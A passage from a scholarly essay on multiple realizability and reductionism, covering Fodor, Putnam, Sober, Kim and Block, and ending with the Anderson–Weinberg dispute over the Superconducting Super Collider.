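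Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, object that Gresham's law does not apply to money in general. In the early 1390s the Duchess of Brabant set up a mint near that of her rival, the Count of Flanders, to make coins that looked like his but contained slightly less metal. Ordinary people accepted both at the same value. Mint masters could tell them apart, so they could melt the better coins, strike lighter ones and keep the difference. Nobody can do this with shells or paper, so Todorović and Bregant conclude that metal is the law's only physical realizer.

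Todorović and Bregant are probably right that dollar bills and cheques were bad examples, since nobody gains by turning either into something else. But melting does not seem essential. People would have the same reason to hold back any money worth more in another use, as cocoa beans might be. Being made of metal is also not enough for the law to apply. Todorović and Bregant mention that a government has to enforce the exchange rate between the two coins. The physics of metals does not determine a legal rate, and the same gold disc could be legal tender in one country and a medal in another. So even if Gresham's law holds only for metal coins, the economic kinds in it still do not correspond to physical kinds. In any case, Fodor had said that readers who disliked the example could substitute any true generalization of a future economics.

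Fodor's case from psychology was weaker. He noted that nobody had firm data for any but the crudest correspondence between kinds of psychological state and kinds of neural state, and that the nervous system might well reach the same psychological end by many neural means. But a lack of evidence for a closer correspondence is not evidence against one. Bermúdez and Cahen (2020), in *Fodor on multiple realizability and nonreductive physicalism*, also argue that he considered the wrong kind of realizer. They agree that mental events will not reduce to individual patterns of neural firing, but they think that averages over whole populations of neurons are better candidates and favour reduction. Such averages would not help with Fodor's other example, a computer that has psychological states but no neurons.

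Fodor argued that scientists could have evidence for token physicalism without finding kinds that match, which a reductionist might deny. Suppose that a neural event accompanies every thought of a certain kind, but that the neural events are of different kinds on different occasions. If neurologists could explain why these events all have the effects by which psychologists classify the thought, that would support token physicalism just as well as matching kinds would. Fodor concluded that the point of reduction is to find the physical mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws, and that scientists can do this without matching any kinds.

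This also gave Fodor an explanation of why there are special sciences. He thought we would still need psychology even if we could observe every neuron, because psychologists' generalizations group together things that neurologists have to separate. The usual explanation is that we can't do without psychology because particles are too small and brains too well hidden. In 1997 Fodor took up the question of why generalizations like those of psychology exist at all.

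### Laws with exceptions

Fodor's second argument starts from the fact that the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. For example, people who fully intend to do something sometimes fail, for physiological reasons that do not interest psychologists. Fodor assumed that the basic laws of physics have no exceptions. If the physical law (3) and the bridge laws (2a) and (2b) all hold without exception, then the special-science law (1) must as well. A reductionist who admits that (1) has exceptions must therefore find some in physics or in the bridge laws. Fodor did not want the unity of science to depend on physics having exceptions. But if the bridge laws have exceptions, they no longer guarantee that every psychological event is a physical one.

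If S₁ has many realizers, the difficulty disappears. Suppose that A₁ to A₉ each lead by physical law to some realizer of S₂, but A₁₀ does not. Whenever A₁₀ realizes S₁, the higher-level law has an exception, but no law of physics does. This is Fodor's explanation of why special-science laws have exceptions, though Todorović and Bregant complain that he never gives one. Fodor added that economists could remove the exceptions by recognizing as many kinds of money as there are physical realizations of it, but they would then have nothing to say about money as such.

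The argument works only against someone who insists on deriving (1) exactly as it stands. By 1970 Nagel allowed that a reduction may yield an approximation to the older law, and a physicist who derived "S₁ leads to S₂, except when A₁₀ realizes it" would have improved on the original. Fodor's diagnosis also fits only some exceptions. Someone who decides to answer the phone may trip over the cat on the way, even if the realizer of the decision was normal. No exceptionless physical law links a brain state to a later action, because something can always intervene. This is a problem for the classical scheme, in which P₁ guarantees P₂, and equally for Fodor, who kept exceptionless laws between the individual realizers.

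### What a derivation needs

Richardson (1979), in *Functionalism and Reductionism*, replied that multiple realizability is consistent with reduction as Nagel defended it. Nagel's detailed examples all use two-way links. But Richardson argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that deriving a law requires only one-way links, which give physical conditions sufficient for the higher-level ones. If so, Fodor's demand for a matching physical kind was his own addition to Nagel's account. *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction* points out that textbook accounts of Nagel's model also require two-way links.

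One-way links are enough for most of the derivation. If A₁ is sufficient for S₁ and B₁ for S₂, the physical law that A₁ leads to B₁ implies that anything in state A₁ will come to be in state S₂, and the same goes for the other listed realizers. It does not follow that *everything* in state S₁ will come to be in S₂, because S₁ might have a realizer that is not on the list. So Richardson was right that multiple realizers do not block the derivation, but it also requires showing that the list is complete. As the encyclopedia notes, his reply does little to help the identity theory, which needs one physical kind for pain rather than a list.

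Fodor's argument therefore depends on the premises that a reduction's bridge statements must be laws and that a disjunction of unlike physical kinds can never be a kind that appears in laws. He acknowledged in a note that many philosophers of science held weaker versions of reductionism than the one he was attacking, though he suspected that many of those had the same defect.

Some critics object to Fodor's notion of a kind. *Revisiting Fodor's Argument Against the Unity of Science* presents a dilemma about "proper laws", the laws whose terms Fodor counted as kinds. If proper laws have no exceptions, the argument contradicts itself, because the special sciences would have no proper laws. If they are merely laws that avoid arbitrary classifications, then special-science kinds are not natural. The first objection fails, since Fodor used "proper" only to separate a science's own laws from bridge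 laws, and he said that some proper laws have exceptions. The second is more of a problem for him. Todorović and Bregant also hold that human interests help to decide how economists and psychologists classify things. If such interests are enough to make something a kind in economics, it is hard to see why a long physical disjunction could not be a kind for someone with a use for it.

### The peg and the board

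Hilary Putnam's essay "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975) gives an argument that would hold even if every derivation succeeded. His example is a board with two holes, a square 1 inch on a side and a circle 1 inch across. A rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on a side, fits through the square hole but not the round one.

Geometry explains why the peg passes through the square hole but not the round one. The peg is 1/16 of an inch narrower than the square hole, but each of its faces measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too wide to go straight into a round hole 1 inch across. Tilting the peg doesn't help, because at some moment on its way through, half its volume would be on each side of the hole. Any flat cut that halves a cube of this size has an area of at least 0.88 square inches, which is larger than the round hole's area of 0.79 square inches.

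A physicist with unlimited computing power could instead start from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board and calculate that the peg passes through one hole but not the other. Putnam did not mind whether people called this a bad explanation or no explanation. In *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details*, Haug quotes his reason, that the particle account conceals the features that matter (shape, size and rigidity). The geometrical account is correct "whether the peg consists of molecules, or continuous rigid substance, or whatever". Putnam held that more general explanations are objectively better, because scientists are looking for laws and general explanations bring them out. He was disputing whether the particle account is sufficient as an explanation, so he could grant that the particles determine the result and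 that the physicist can deduce it from them.

Alan Garfinkel, whom Putnam quoted with approval, gave an example from ecology. If someone asks why a rabbit got eaten, a good answer is that there were a lot of foxes around. One could also describe how this rabbit ran into a particular fox and how quickly each reacted. But the rabbit would probably have been eaten even if the foxes had been in other places, and the longer account obscures this.

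Philip Kitcher made the same kind of argument about genetics in "1953 and All That" (1984). Classical geneticists explain patterns of inheritance by meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Chromosomes come in pairs, which separate during meiosis so that each egg or sperm gets one chromosome from each pair. For Kitcher, the relevant fact is that meiosis separates pairs. Such processes, in a phrase Haug quotes, are "realized in a motley of molecular ways", and adding the molecular details would only obscure that fact. Richardson had used the reduction of classical to molecular genetics as his model of how reduction is possible despite many realizers. The two positions are compatible, because Richardson was defending a derivation and Kitcher denied that the derivation explains anything.

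### Sober's reply

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, answered that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. Someone who says that the peg went through the square hole because it is green is mistaken, since the colour had no effect, but describing the particles is not a mistake, even if it gives more detail than the listener wants.

Asking what would have happened with different particles does not show that the particles are as irrelevant as the colour. If the peg had consisted of different particles but had the same overall dimensions, it would still have gone through the square hole and not the round one, just as it would have if it had been red. But to show that the result depends on the dimensions *and not on the particles*, one also has to keep every particle as it is and change the dimensions. That is physically impossible,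 so the test gives no useful result. On the standard theory of such conditionals, it is trivially true both that the peg would still have fitted and that it would not.

Sober's own example is smoking. Suppose that cigarette smoke always contains one of two harmful ingredients, A₁ or A₂. The probability that a smoker gets lung cancer is then an average, weighted by how common each ingredient is:

Pr(cancer | smoking) = Pr(cancer | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | smoking) + Pr(cancer | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | smoking)

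If, to use invented figures, A₁ gives a 20 per cent risk of cancer, A₂ gives 5 per cent, and each is in half of all cigarettes, smokers as a group have a 12.5 per cent risk. A smoker who learns which ingredient was in their cigarettes learns something important about their own risk. The two ingredients might also cause different tumours that need different treatments. Smoking has more than one realizer here, but it would be absurd to say that the ingredients explain nothing. Sober remarks that cancer research may be better off because oncologists have not taken up Putnam's argument.

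This is convincing as far as it goes, and it defeats the claim that lower-level explanations are always worthless or terrible. Sober went on to argue that scientists aim at depth as well as generality, and that no objective rule ranks one above the other, so the choice between a unified account of several pegs and a separate account of each is a matter of taste. He allowed that unity can be a reason to accept a theory, but thought that once people accept both accounts as true, unity gives them no reason to prefer one as an explanation.

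"Taste" seems the wrong word, because which explanation is better depends on the question someone has asked. Someone who asks why pegs of oak, steel and ice all stick at the round hole wants to know what they have in common, and three separate particle histories do not answer that until somebody works out the shape from them. Someone who asks why the oak peg splintered needs to know about the wood. Sober considered the suggestion that only higher-level sciences capture what the different cases share, but set it aside because it concerns what physicists can describe, whereas Putnam and Fodor had been arguing about what they can explain. But if the question is about what the cases share, physicists must be able to describe it in order to explain it.

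Sober replied to Fodor that the derivation with long disjunctions looks like a good explanation. Its premises and conclusion are all true by physical necessity, and he could not see why the word "or" should spoil it. Ordinary laws also contain implicit disjunctions. For example, water at a certain pressure boils at 101 °C, at 102 °C and so on, which people shorten to "above 100 °C". One can answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, whereas different realizers work in different ways. Sober accepted the difference but did not think it showed that laws cannot be disjunctive. Fodor had warned that allowing disjunctive laws would mean giving up his account of what a kind is. Sober pointed out that this is a reason to hope there are no such laws, but not evidence that there are none.

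Sober also noticed that the multiple realizability argument itself takes a good deal for granted. To call A₁ a realizer of S₁ is to say that a thing has S₁ solely in virtue of having A₁, so A₁ settles that the thing has S₁. Anyone who uses the argument therefore already accepts determination from below. Let Φ be a complete physical description of a system at some time, and M all its higher-level properties at that time. If Φ settles M, then adding M to Φ rules out nothing that Φ had not ruled out, and for any later event E

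Pr(E | Φ and M) = Pr(E | Φ).

Sober calls this the causal completeness of physics. The other sciences lack it, because adding a physical fact to a higher-level one usually changes the probability. In the smoking example, adding the fact about the ingredient to the fact of smoking changes the probability from 12.5 per cent to 20 or to 5. Opponents of reduction who rely on multiple realizability are committed to the completeness of physics. Sober did not try to show that determination is true. Completeness also does not imply that the physical account answers every question best, as the example of the three pegs shows.

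### Later defences of autonomy

In a footnote to his essay, Putnam wrote that even if human psychology could exist only in ordinary protoplasm, identifying psychological states with their physical realizations would have no explanatory value in psychology. This suggests that he did not think his point depended on multiple realizability. Sober found the remark puzzling and left it out of the argument he criticized.

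Haug takes this route in defending *explanatory autonomy*, the claim that some special-science explanation of a fact is objectively better than any explanation of it in fundamental physics. In his view, an explanation can be better because it leaves out irrelevant details, even if it applies to no more cases. For example, two sets of equations can describe a ball that moves in a straight line without spinning. One includes spin, set to zero, and the other omits it. Both apply to exactly the same balls, but the second better explains where the ball ends up. Haug says the same of the peg. A square has only one measurement, its side, while the physicist's description has to include the type of particles and the bonds between them. Replacing the square with a disjunction of all its possible realizers would not help the reductionist, because each disjunct would still contain the irrelevant details.

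But how does anyone know that the details are irrelevant, except by finding that the peg behaves the same way when they vary? Haug answers that people can discover and confirm the generalization about pegs without knowing anything about the particles. This shows that the particles are irrelevant to confirming the generalization, but it doesn't settle whether they are irrelevant to explaining it.

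*Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?* (Robertson 2021) begins with Barry Loewer's 2009 criticism that Fodor wavered between two meanings of autonomy. The first is that ecologists can work without consulting quantum physicists, which is true but may only reflect that the equations are too hard for them. The second is that fixing all the physical facts would still leave the biological and economic facts open. Fodor could not accept this, because he believed that the physical facts determine the higher-level ones.

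Robertson thinks autonomy can be partial without being an illusion. A self-governing region can depend on the national government for money and still run its own schools. If matter obeyed classical laws, atoms would be unstable and there would be no organisms, so physics matters a great deal to biology in this respect. Yet the revolution in physics that began in 1905 left ecology and geology much as they were.

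Robertson's solution develops an account that James Woodward published in 2018. The physical details are relevant taken by themselves, but some of them become irrelevant once the higher-level facts are given. In terms of probability, the higher-level fact M *screens off* a detail D if

Pr(E | M and D) = Pr(E | M).

The peg passes this test because, given its size, shape and rigidity, whether it is oak or steel makes no difference to the outcome. The invented smoking example fails because the ingredient changes the risk even among people known to smoke. Once we know that someone smokes, the position of each smoke molecule might still make no difference to the risk, so the generalization about smokers could be autonomous from some physical details and not from others. This test is better than Putnam's generality or Sober's taste because it has an objective answer in each case and does not require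 the same answer for every science.

It also separates autonomy from the failure of reduction, which Fodor had linked. Robertson's main example is thermodynamics, a special science within physics. For someone who knows the volume, temperature and amount of a gas, learning where each molecule is will hardly ever change what pressure they should expect. Thermodynamics is autonomous from those details, even though the ideal gas law is Nagel's standard example of a law that reduces to mechanics.

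## Reductionist replies: disjunctions and local reduction, 1969 to 1997

Reductionists replied to Putnam within two years. In 1969 David Lewis reviewed the book in which Putnam's paper first appeared, and suggested that a mental term may denote different brain states in different species "or even different individuals", in the words of the abstract in the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*. An identity theorist could then accept that pain has different physical bases in mammals and octopuses, and still identify it with a brain state in each.

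Lewis's analogy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, uses three claims about a lottery: there is only one winning number, the winning number is 03, and the winning number is 61. They seem inconsistent, but all three can be true if there is one winning number *per week*, 03 this week and 61 last week. Similarly, pain can have one physical realization per type of nervous system, perhaps the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) in humans and something else in molluscs.

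The comparison depends on a view that Lewis shared with the philosopher David Armstrong about what mental words mean. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that people use "pain" for whatever occurrence is typically caused by pinpricks and burns and typically causes winces and groans. Scientists then find out what that occurrence is. Similarly, "the winning number" refers to whichever number came up in the draw.

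The lottery example also shows a drawback of Lewis's reply. The winning numbers 03 and 61 are united by the draw, not by anything in arithmetic. If "pain" works the same way, a physiologist could identify the realizer in every species without finding anything physiological that all pains share.

### Temperature in gases, solids and empty space

Several philosophers of science argued that physicists already reduce properties one domain at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Clifford Hooker, Berent Enç and Patricia Churchland with examples from the 1980s, and John Bickle defended the same strategy in 1998. Their favourite example was temperature, which is the textbook case of reduction even though its physical basis varies. In a gas it is mean molecular kinetic energy. In a solid, where a lattice confines the molecules to small vibrations, they identified it with mean *maximal* kinetic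 energy. It is different again in a plasma, where the molecules have broken apart, and a vacuum can have a temperature although it contains no molecules.

The list overstates some of the differences. In classical mechanics, an atom vibrating in a crystal has a mean kinetic energy of (3/2)kT, as in a gas, and so do the ions and electrons of a plasma in equilibrium. The vacuum is different, because its temperature is that of the radiation in it. A cubic metre of empty space enclosed by walls at 300 K holds about 6 × 10⁻⁶ joules of radiation. Doubling the absolute temperature would multiply that energy by 16 but only double the energy of an ideal gas.

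Physicists also have one definition that covers all these systems. Suppose that W is the number of microscopic arrangements open to a system with energy E. Its entropy S is k ln W, and its temperature at fixed volume satisfies

1/T = dS/dE.

For an ideal gas of N atoms, W is proportional to E^(3N/2), so 1/T = 3Nk/(2E). The mean energy per atom is therefore (3/2)kT, which is the bridge law in Nagel's example. The same definition of temperature gives the fourth-power law for radiation.

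Temperature therefore shows that unlike realizers do not by themselves make a property irreducible, but it is an awkward model for a reduction that is *only* local. Gases, crystals and radiation share a general physical property that underlies the separate identifications, and nobody has found a counterpart for pain. The philosopher Nick Zangwill (not Anderson's biographer) objected in 1992 that the thermodynamic example is irrelevant to the philosophy of mind.

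### Kim's restricted bridge laws

Jaegwon Kim developed Lewis's suggestion into a full theory of reduction. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he granted that mental kinds are multiply realizable but argued that philosophers had misjudged the consequences, and that psychology might turn out not to be a single science.

Some opponents of reduction had responded to multiple realizability by requiring only that a realizer be *sufficient* for the mental property. Kim thought this too weak. Engineers who want to build a machine with a certain psychology must control when each mental state occurs and also when it does not, so for that type of machine they need a physical condition that is both necessary and sufficient. He therefore kept the two-way link and limited its range. According to his *structure-restricted correlation thesis*, anything with a mental property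 M belongs to some physical structure type T and has some physical property P, such that by law things of type T have M when and only when they have P. The bridge law becomes

Tx → (Mx ⇄ Px).

This provides the link that Nagel's account requires for substituting terms, but only within T. With one such law for each mental term, a scientist could derive the psychology of things of type T from their physiology. If the same psychology is true of humans, reptiles and Martians, there will be three derivations, one for each. Kim called these local reductions and suspected that they are the norm in science.

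Kim's disagreement with Fodor on this point is partly verbal. Fodor had said that scientists should look for the physical mechanisms behind each instance of a higher-level law. Kim replied that finding them is "a form of inter-theoretic reduction if anything is". But local reductions leave open whether pain in general, as opposed to human pain, reduces to anything.

### Jade, arthritis and lupus

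The obvious candidate is the disjunction of all the realizers. If Nₕ realizes pain in humans, Nᵣ in reptiles and Nₘ in Martians, pain might be the property of having Nₕ or Nᵣ or Nₘ. Fodor had ruled this out because he held that a disjunction of unlike kinds is not itself a kind. Kim found this reasoning circular, since Fodor counted something as a kind only if it appears in laws, but denied that generalizations containing these disjunctions are laws because the disjunctions are not kinds.

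Kim's independent test is whether a property is projectible. If "All Fs are G" is a law, then observing Fs that are G makes it more reasonable to expect the next F to be G. Jade fails this test because two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite, both count as jade. Suppose that millions of jade samples have all been green, and we then learn from the records that every one was jadeite. The samples strongly support the claim that jadeite is green, but they are not evidence about nephrite, so we should no longer regard "Jade is green" as well confirmed.

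Block makes the same point with a medical example. Suppose doctors have 50,000 records of people with rheumatoid arthritis whom ibuprofen helped, and no contrary cases. Everyone in the records has arthritis, so everyone in them has "arthritis or lupus". If that disjunction were projectible, the records would strongly support the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus. But this claim entails that ibuprofen helps everyone with lupus, and the records contain no information about lupus.

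Suppose that before the study the arthritis claim and the lupus claim each have a 10 per cent chance of being true, independently of the other. The combined claim then has a 1 per cent chance. If the records raise the arthritis claim to 99 per cent, the combined claim rises to 9.9 per cent. The evidence therefore favours the combined claim, but only by confirming the arthritis half. The lupus claim stays at 10 per cent, and the combined claim can't be more probable than that without evidence about lupus.

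A kind can be described as a disjunction and still support generalizations. Every emerald is either African or non-African, yet green African emeralds give us reason to expect green ones elsewhere. Kim attributed this to a resemblance among emeralds in the way that matters for their colour, which a disjunction of unlike kinds does not guarantee.

### The dilemma about pain

Kim then asks why pain should be treated differently from jade. If the list of realizers includes every one that the laws of nature allow, then something is in pain if and only if it has a property on the list. Fodor might object that no law can link pain to a disjunction this messy. Block answers that Kim needs only something weaker than a law. If it is a law that metals expand when heated, then by natural necessity every heated metal either expands or is made of green cheese. Nobody would call the second statement a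 law, but it must be true as long as the laws of nature hold.

This puts the opponent of reduction in a dilemma. If the disjunction is a genuine kind, a bridge law can link it to pain, and the argument from multiple realizability no longer blocks reduction. If it is not a kind, because it is not projectible, then pain seems not to be projectible either, since it occurs in exactly the same cases. There would then be no general science of pain to call irreducible. Only narrower kinds such as human pain would remain, and those reduce locally.

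Kim also argued more directly against functionalists, who say that to be in pain is to have some property that plays a certain causal role. If only Nₕ, Nᵣ and Nₘ play that role, then having a property that plays it is having one of those three. This is too strong as a claim of identity, because something could play the role in a world with different physical laws, where none of our realizers exist. Loewer (2009) mentions this possibility in *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*. But the dilemma needs only the weaker claim that pain and the disjunction always occur together under the actual laws.

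A further argument is about causes rather than evidence. It starts from Kim's *causal inheritance principle*, according to which an instance of a mental property has exactly the causal powers of the physical property that realizes it. Kim thought that denying this would mean accepting powers that "magically emerge" at the higher level.

1. Scientists group things into kinds by their causal powers.
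2. Each instance of pain has the causal powers of its realizer on that occasion.
3. The realizers of pain in different structure types have different causal powers.
4. So instances of pain with different realizers belong to different kinds, and pain as such is not a scientific kind.

Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. Kim argued that if this is true because of how human brains are wired, we have no reason to expect it of Martians whose brains are wired differently.

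Kim offered two ways to accept this result. One can accept disjunctive kinds and identify pain with the disjunction, or one can say that "pain" expresses a useful concept but does not pick out a single property in the world. On the second option, people would still be in pain, just as there are still tables although no scientist has a theory of tables as such, and "Psychology remains scientific, though perhaps not a science." Kim did not want to promote either option.

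Both arguments require more than the claim that physical facts determine higher-level ones. Kim assumed that regularities among mental states result from connections among their physical realizers and can be explained by those connections. He attributed this assumption to most functionalists, including Fodor. Someone could reject it by following Putnam, who denied that a particle-by-particle account explains why the peg fits, and still agree that the particles determine whether it fits.

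### Sharing some causal powers

The causal argument has a gap between its third and fourth steps. McClamrock pointed out in *Emergence Unscathed* (1993) that Kim's conclusion follows only if *every* causal kind separates instances with different realizers. Causal inheritance supports at most the claim that *some* causal kind separates them. Two pains may differ in some of their causal powers and still share the ones that matter to a psychologist.

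McClamrock's first example is the classification of orbiting bodies, which depends on mass, position and motion but not on chemical composition. Kim could accept this example, because mass is a physical property that all the bodies have. A variable in a computer program is a harder case for him. During a single run it may move between memory locations, or from memory to disk, and the machine may store it in compressed or uncompressed form. McClamrock says that these physical states typically have nothing in common that distinguishes them from the states that implement other variables. They are states of one variable because of their role in the whole program.

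This objection succeeds against step 4, because grouping things by some of their causal powers is still grouping them by causal powers. It does not show that pains in different creatures share enough causal powers to support a science. McClamrock conceded jade to the reductionists, since he considered it a degenerate case, and thought philosophers should look instead at sciences that have had some success with multiply realizable kinds.

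### Fodor on why pain is not like jade

Fodor answered Kim in *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous after All These Years* (1997). Block reports that Fodor distinguished closed disjunctions from open ones. Jade is closed, because only jadeite and nephrite could ever be jade, and glass treated to look and behave like jade would not be. Pain is open, because something made of silicon could feel pain even if nothing made of silicon ever has. Block thinks this distinction helps Kim, because if a disjunction of two minerals is not projectible, a disjunction with no fixed list of members seems even less likely to be.

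Kim held that if two predicates apply to the same things in every physically possible situation, either both are projectible or neither is. Fodor's other reply, Loewer reports, is that confirmation depends on the predicates themselves and not only on what they apply to. "Pain" could then be projectible even if the long disjunction is not. Block agrees that on the usual notion of projectibility, which concerns justified belief, one predicate can be projectible when the other is not, because someone may not know that they are equivalent. He takes Kim to need an objective notion of evidential support that does not depend on what anyone knows.

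Fodor's reply explains how psychologists can be justified in generalizing about pain before they know its realizers, but not why they should continue once they know. A jade dealer who learns that every sample was jadeite ought to stop generalizing to nephrite, and it seems that a psychologist who has studied only humans should likewise stop generalizing to Martians.

But the trouble in Kim's jade example comes from a biased sample. Bodies at the same temperature exchange no net heat when in contact, whether they are gases, liquids, crystals or radiation. Someone who has seen this hold for such different systems has good reason to expect it of the next material, even one with an unfamiliar structure. A property with unlike realizers can therefore still be projectible, provided that the evidence comes from a good range of them. Whether pain resembles temperature or jade in this respect is an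 empirical question.

Fodor seems to have thought so too. Loewer quotes his remark that "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains". Fodor admitted he did not know why there should be any such laws if physics governs every particle. Loewer says Fodor also used to tell a story in which God gives the angels a list of psychological laws and lets them choose any physics that will implement it. On Loewer's reading, Fodor believed that physical facts and laws do not settle which psychological generalizations are laws. Loewer finds this immensely implausible, because if physical laws fix what every particle does, additional psychological laws look redundant. Fodor's case against Kim does not depend on such additional laws, since temperature is projectible across its realizers without any laws beyond those of physics.

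### Block's compromise

Block concluded that Kim was right about some properties of mental states and wrong about others. During the Second World War, dentists in the US Air Force found that pilots in unpressurized planes sometimes felt toothache connected with earlier dental work. Air expanding in their sinuses had apparently revived pain from treatment without a local anaesthetic. Some people who have lost a hand feel it being touched when someone touches their cheek, because the brain areas that receive signals from the hand and the cheek are next to each other. Block calls these *realization properties*. They probably reflect how human nervous systems happen to be built, so there is little reason to expect them in a creature built differently.

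Other regularities may hold across very different creatures. The psychologist Roger Shepard studied how animals and people respond to a stimulus that resembles one they already know. The probability that they treat the two stimuli alike falls roughly exponentially with the distance between the stimuli in an abstract psychological space. Shepard found this pattern in pigeons looking at colours and in people listening to Morse code. He also showed that, given some simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build the pattern into it. Block expects to find it in any evolved perceiver. He attributes such regularities to natural selection, learning and design, working within limits set by the laws of nature. However, pigeons and people are both vertebrates, so these two cases alone do not show that the pattern would hold in a radically different realizer.

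If Block is right, whether something is a kind is relative and a matter of degree. Perception is a good kind for predicting how creatures generalize but a poor one for predicting where an amputee will feel a missing hand. The same is true of the disjunction of all its realizers. If reduction requires a physical *kind*, then in Block's view there is no plain fact about whether psychology reduces. Block's account of projectibility seems better than Kim's or Fodor's because it allows one realizer to be good evidence about another in some respects and not in others.

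Block did not think that reliable predictions about a kind of thing settled the question of causes. You can safely predict that the next pen you buy will not dissolve in its own ink, because designers make sure of that, but it hardly follows that being a pen causes anything. Kim raised the same worry about mental properties in his exclusion argument.

### What local reduction gives up

Critics of local reduction usually object that it sacrifices generality. In 1984 the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the example of a pedestrian in the United States who sees a car accident, runs to a telephone, and dials 9 and then 1. Anyone who knows what the pedestrian saw and wants to do can predict that the next digit will be another 1. A physiological account would link one way of learning the emergency number, and one way of noticing the accident, to one sequence of muscle contractions. But the prediction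 holds for an unlimited number of such combinations, many of which have little in common physiologically.

Kim said that anyone who wants a psychological theory covering all species can have one, as long as they treat it as a conjunction of separate theories and are careful with their inductions. This restriction is a real loss if regularities carry over from one species to another, because a conjunction gives no reason to expect them in a species that nobody has studied. If they don't carry over, the general theory was never worth much. Sober's point that scientists do not always prefer the most general explanation also applies here. The Internet Encyclopedia adds that local reductions might still be worth having because they are simple and ground psychological explanations in physical ones.

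The complaint is more serious if realizers vary within a species. Kim conceded that this may well happen, and that brain injury or development may change the physical basis of a mental state in one person, so he tied his bridge laws to structure types and times instead of species. He thought neuroscientists reasonably assume that members of a species are similar enough to make the search for common mechanisms worthwhile. If that assumption were false, the search might be pointless in practice, but each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology.

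Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a mental state might have several realizers in one person at a single moment, though he stressed that nobody knew whether this was so. Kim had allowed for alternative mechanisms within one system by letting P in his bridge law be a disjunction. But if those mechanisms are unlike each other, then even within one person P is the sort of disjunction that Kim rejected as a scientific kind for pain in general. Kim would then have to divide human pain further or admit that local reduction can also end in a disjunction.

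Money raises this difficulty in an ordinary economy. Germans in the 1920s had gold coins and paper notes at the same time, and Gresham's law is about the relation between the two. Money therefore still has more than one physical realizer when the law is restricted to one country and one decade. Block found it implausible that economics is the science of one specific physical structure. He expected Kim to treat economics instead as mathematics combined with sciences of particular structures, such as human psychology, and he thought it was a good candidate for that analysis.

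Ronald Endicott objected in 1993 that if kinds are divided until each has only one realizer, they may be so narrow that one is no longer reducing types, only identifying particular events. In the extreme case, the theory would cover one person's pain at one moment. The claim that each such pain has a physical basis is no stronger than token physicalism combined with determination, both of which Fodor accepted.

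At that limit patterns can also look like accidents. Loewer quotes an example from Philip Kitcher about John Arbuthnot, who found in the early eighteenth century that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. One could in principle trace the physics and chemistry of every conception, add up the births for each year and show that boys outnumbered girls every time. Kitcher objected that the regularity would still look like a gigantic coincidence, whereas the biologist R. A. Fisher had explained it by natural selection acting on the sex ratio.

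Loewer answers a similar worry about Gresham's law. If the law had no exceptions, someone who knew all the physics and which physical states realize which economic ones could confirm it for every possible case, not only the actual ones, even if no physical kind corresponds to money.

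## Physicists dispute which laws are fundamental, from 1987

In January 1987 the US government decided to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a ring-shaped particle accelerator about 53 miles around. Its best-known target was the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had proposed to explain how a broken symmetry separates the weak nuclear force from electromagnetism. Chandra and colleagues record that Anderson's research on superconductors had laid much of the groundwork for that idea. Anderson nevertheless became one of the machine's most prominent opponents, and his disagreement with particle physicists over the word "fundamental" moved from scientific journals to Congress.

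### The Super Collider hearings

The physicist Steven Weinberg, who had shared a Nobel Prize for unifying the electromagnetic and weak forces, testified for the Superconducting Super Collider. In *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony* (1987), his account of the hearings, Weinberg conceded that research on condensed matter was more likely to produce useful technology soon and was just as profound intellectually. To justify spending $4.4 billion, he therefore had to argue that particle physics is in some sense more fundamental. Anderson denied this. According to a passage from one of Weinberg's books, which a reader quotes in a comment on Peter Woit's *Anderson 90th* (2013), Anderson testified that the results of particle physics are "in no sense more fundamental" than Alan Turing's founding of computer science.

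Anderson also had practical objections. He wrote in *The Case Against the SSC* that he opposed the project only insofar as it competed for resources needed more elsewhere. *Physics Today* reported in August 1987 that he wanted to wait because superconducting technology was improving faster than he had expected.

Martin shows in *Fundamental Disputations* that Anderson's philosophical claim grew blunter over the next few years. In 1972 he had stressed how hard it is to work out the behavior of a whole from the laws of its parts. In 1991 he told a House task force that the laws of complex matter do not contradict those of particle physics but are "simply independent of them". If he meant that the laws of particle physics do not determine the laws of complex matter, he was contradicting the reductionism he had accepted in 1972. But he may have meant only that physicists can discover and use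 the laws of complex matter without knowing those of particle physics, which Weinberg did not dispute.

The two men testified again at a Senate hearing in August 1993. The chairman introduced Anderson as a member of what he thought was a department of applied physics. Anderson answered that he was a fundamental physicist as well, "just … fundamental in somewhat different ways".

The House had already voted to end the project. The Senate approved another $640 million on 30 September, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Back from the Precipice*, but Congress cancelled the collider in October. By then the cost had reached $11 billion, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Professors Deplore Supercollider's Cancellation* (1993). Hsu, in *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, reported that Congress was abandoning 14.7 miles of tunnel. The institute listed poor bookkeeping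 and management among the reasons for the cancellation. Martin also doubts that philosophy ended the project, but he thinks that Anderson and his allies allowed legislators to vote against it without seeming to oppose science. Physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, found the Higgs boson in 2012.

### Weinberg's arrows of explanation

Weinberg rejected much of what people call reductionism. He did not expect particle physics to absorb the other sciences, and he thought biologists and solid-state physicists probably knew all the particle physics they needed. Even a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce only a "mountain of computer tape", in which nobody could recognize turbulence or temperature without already having those concepts. He cited "More Is Different" in support of this point.

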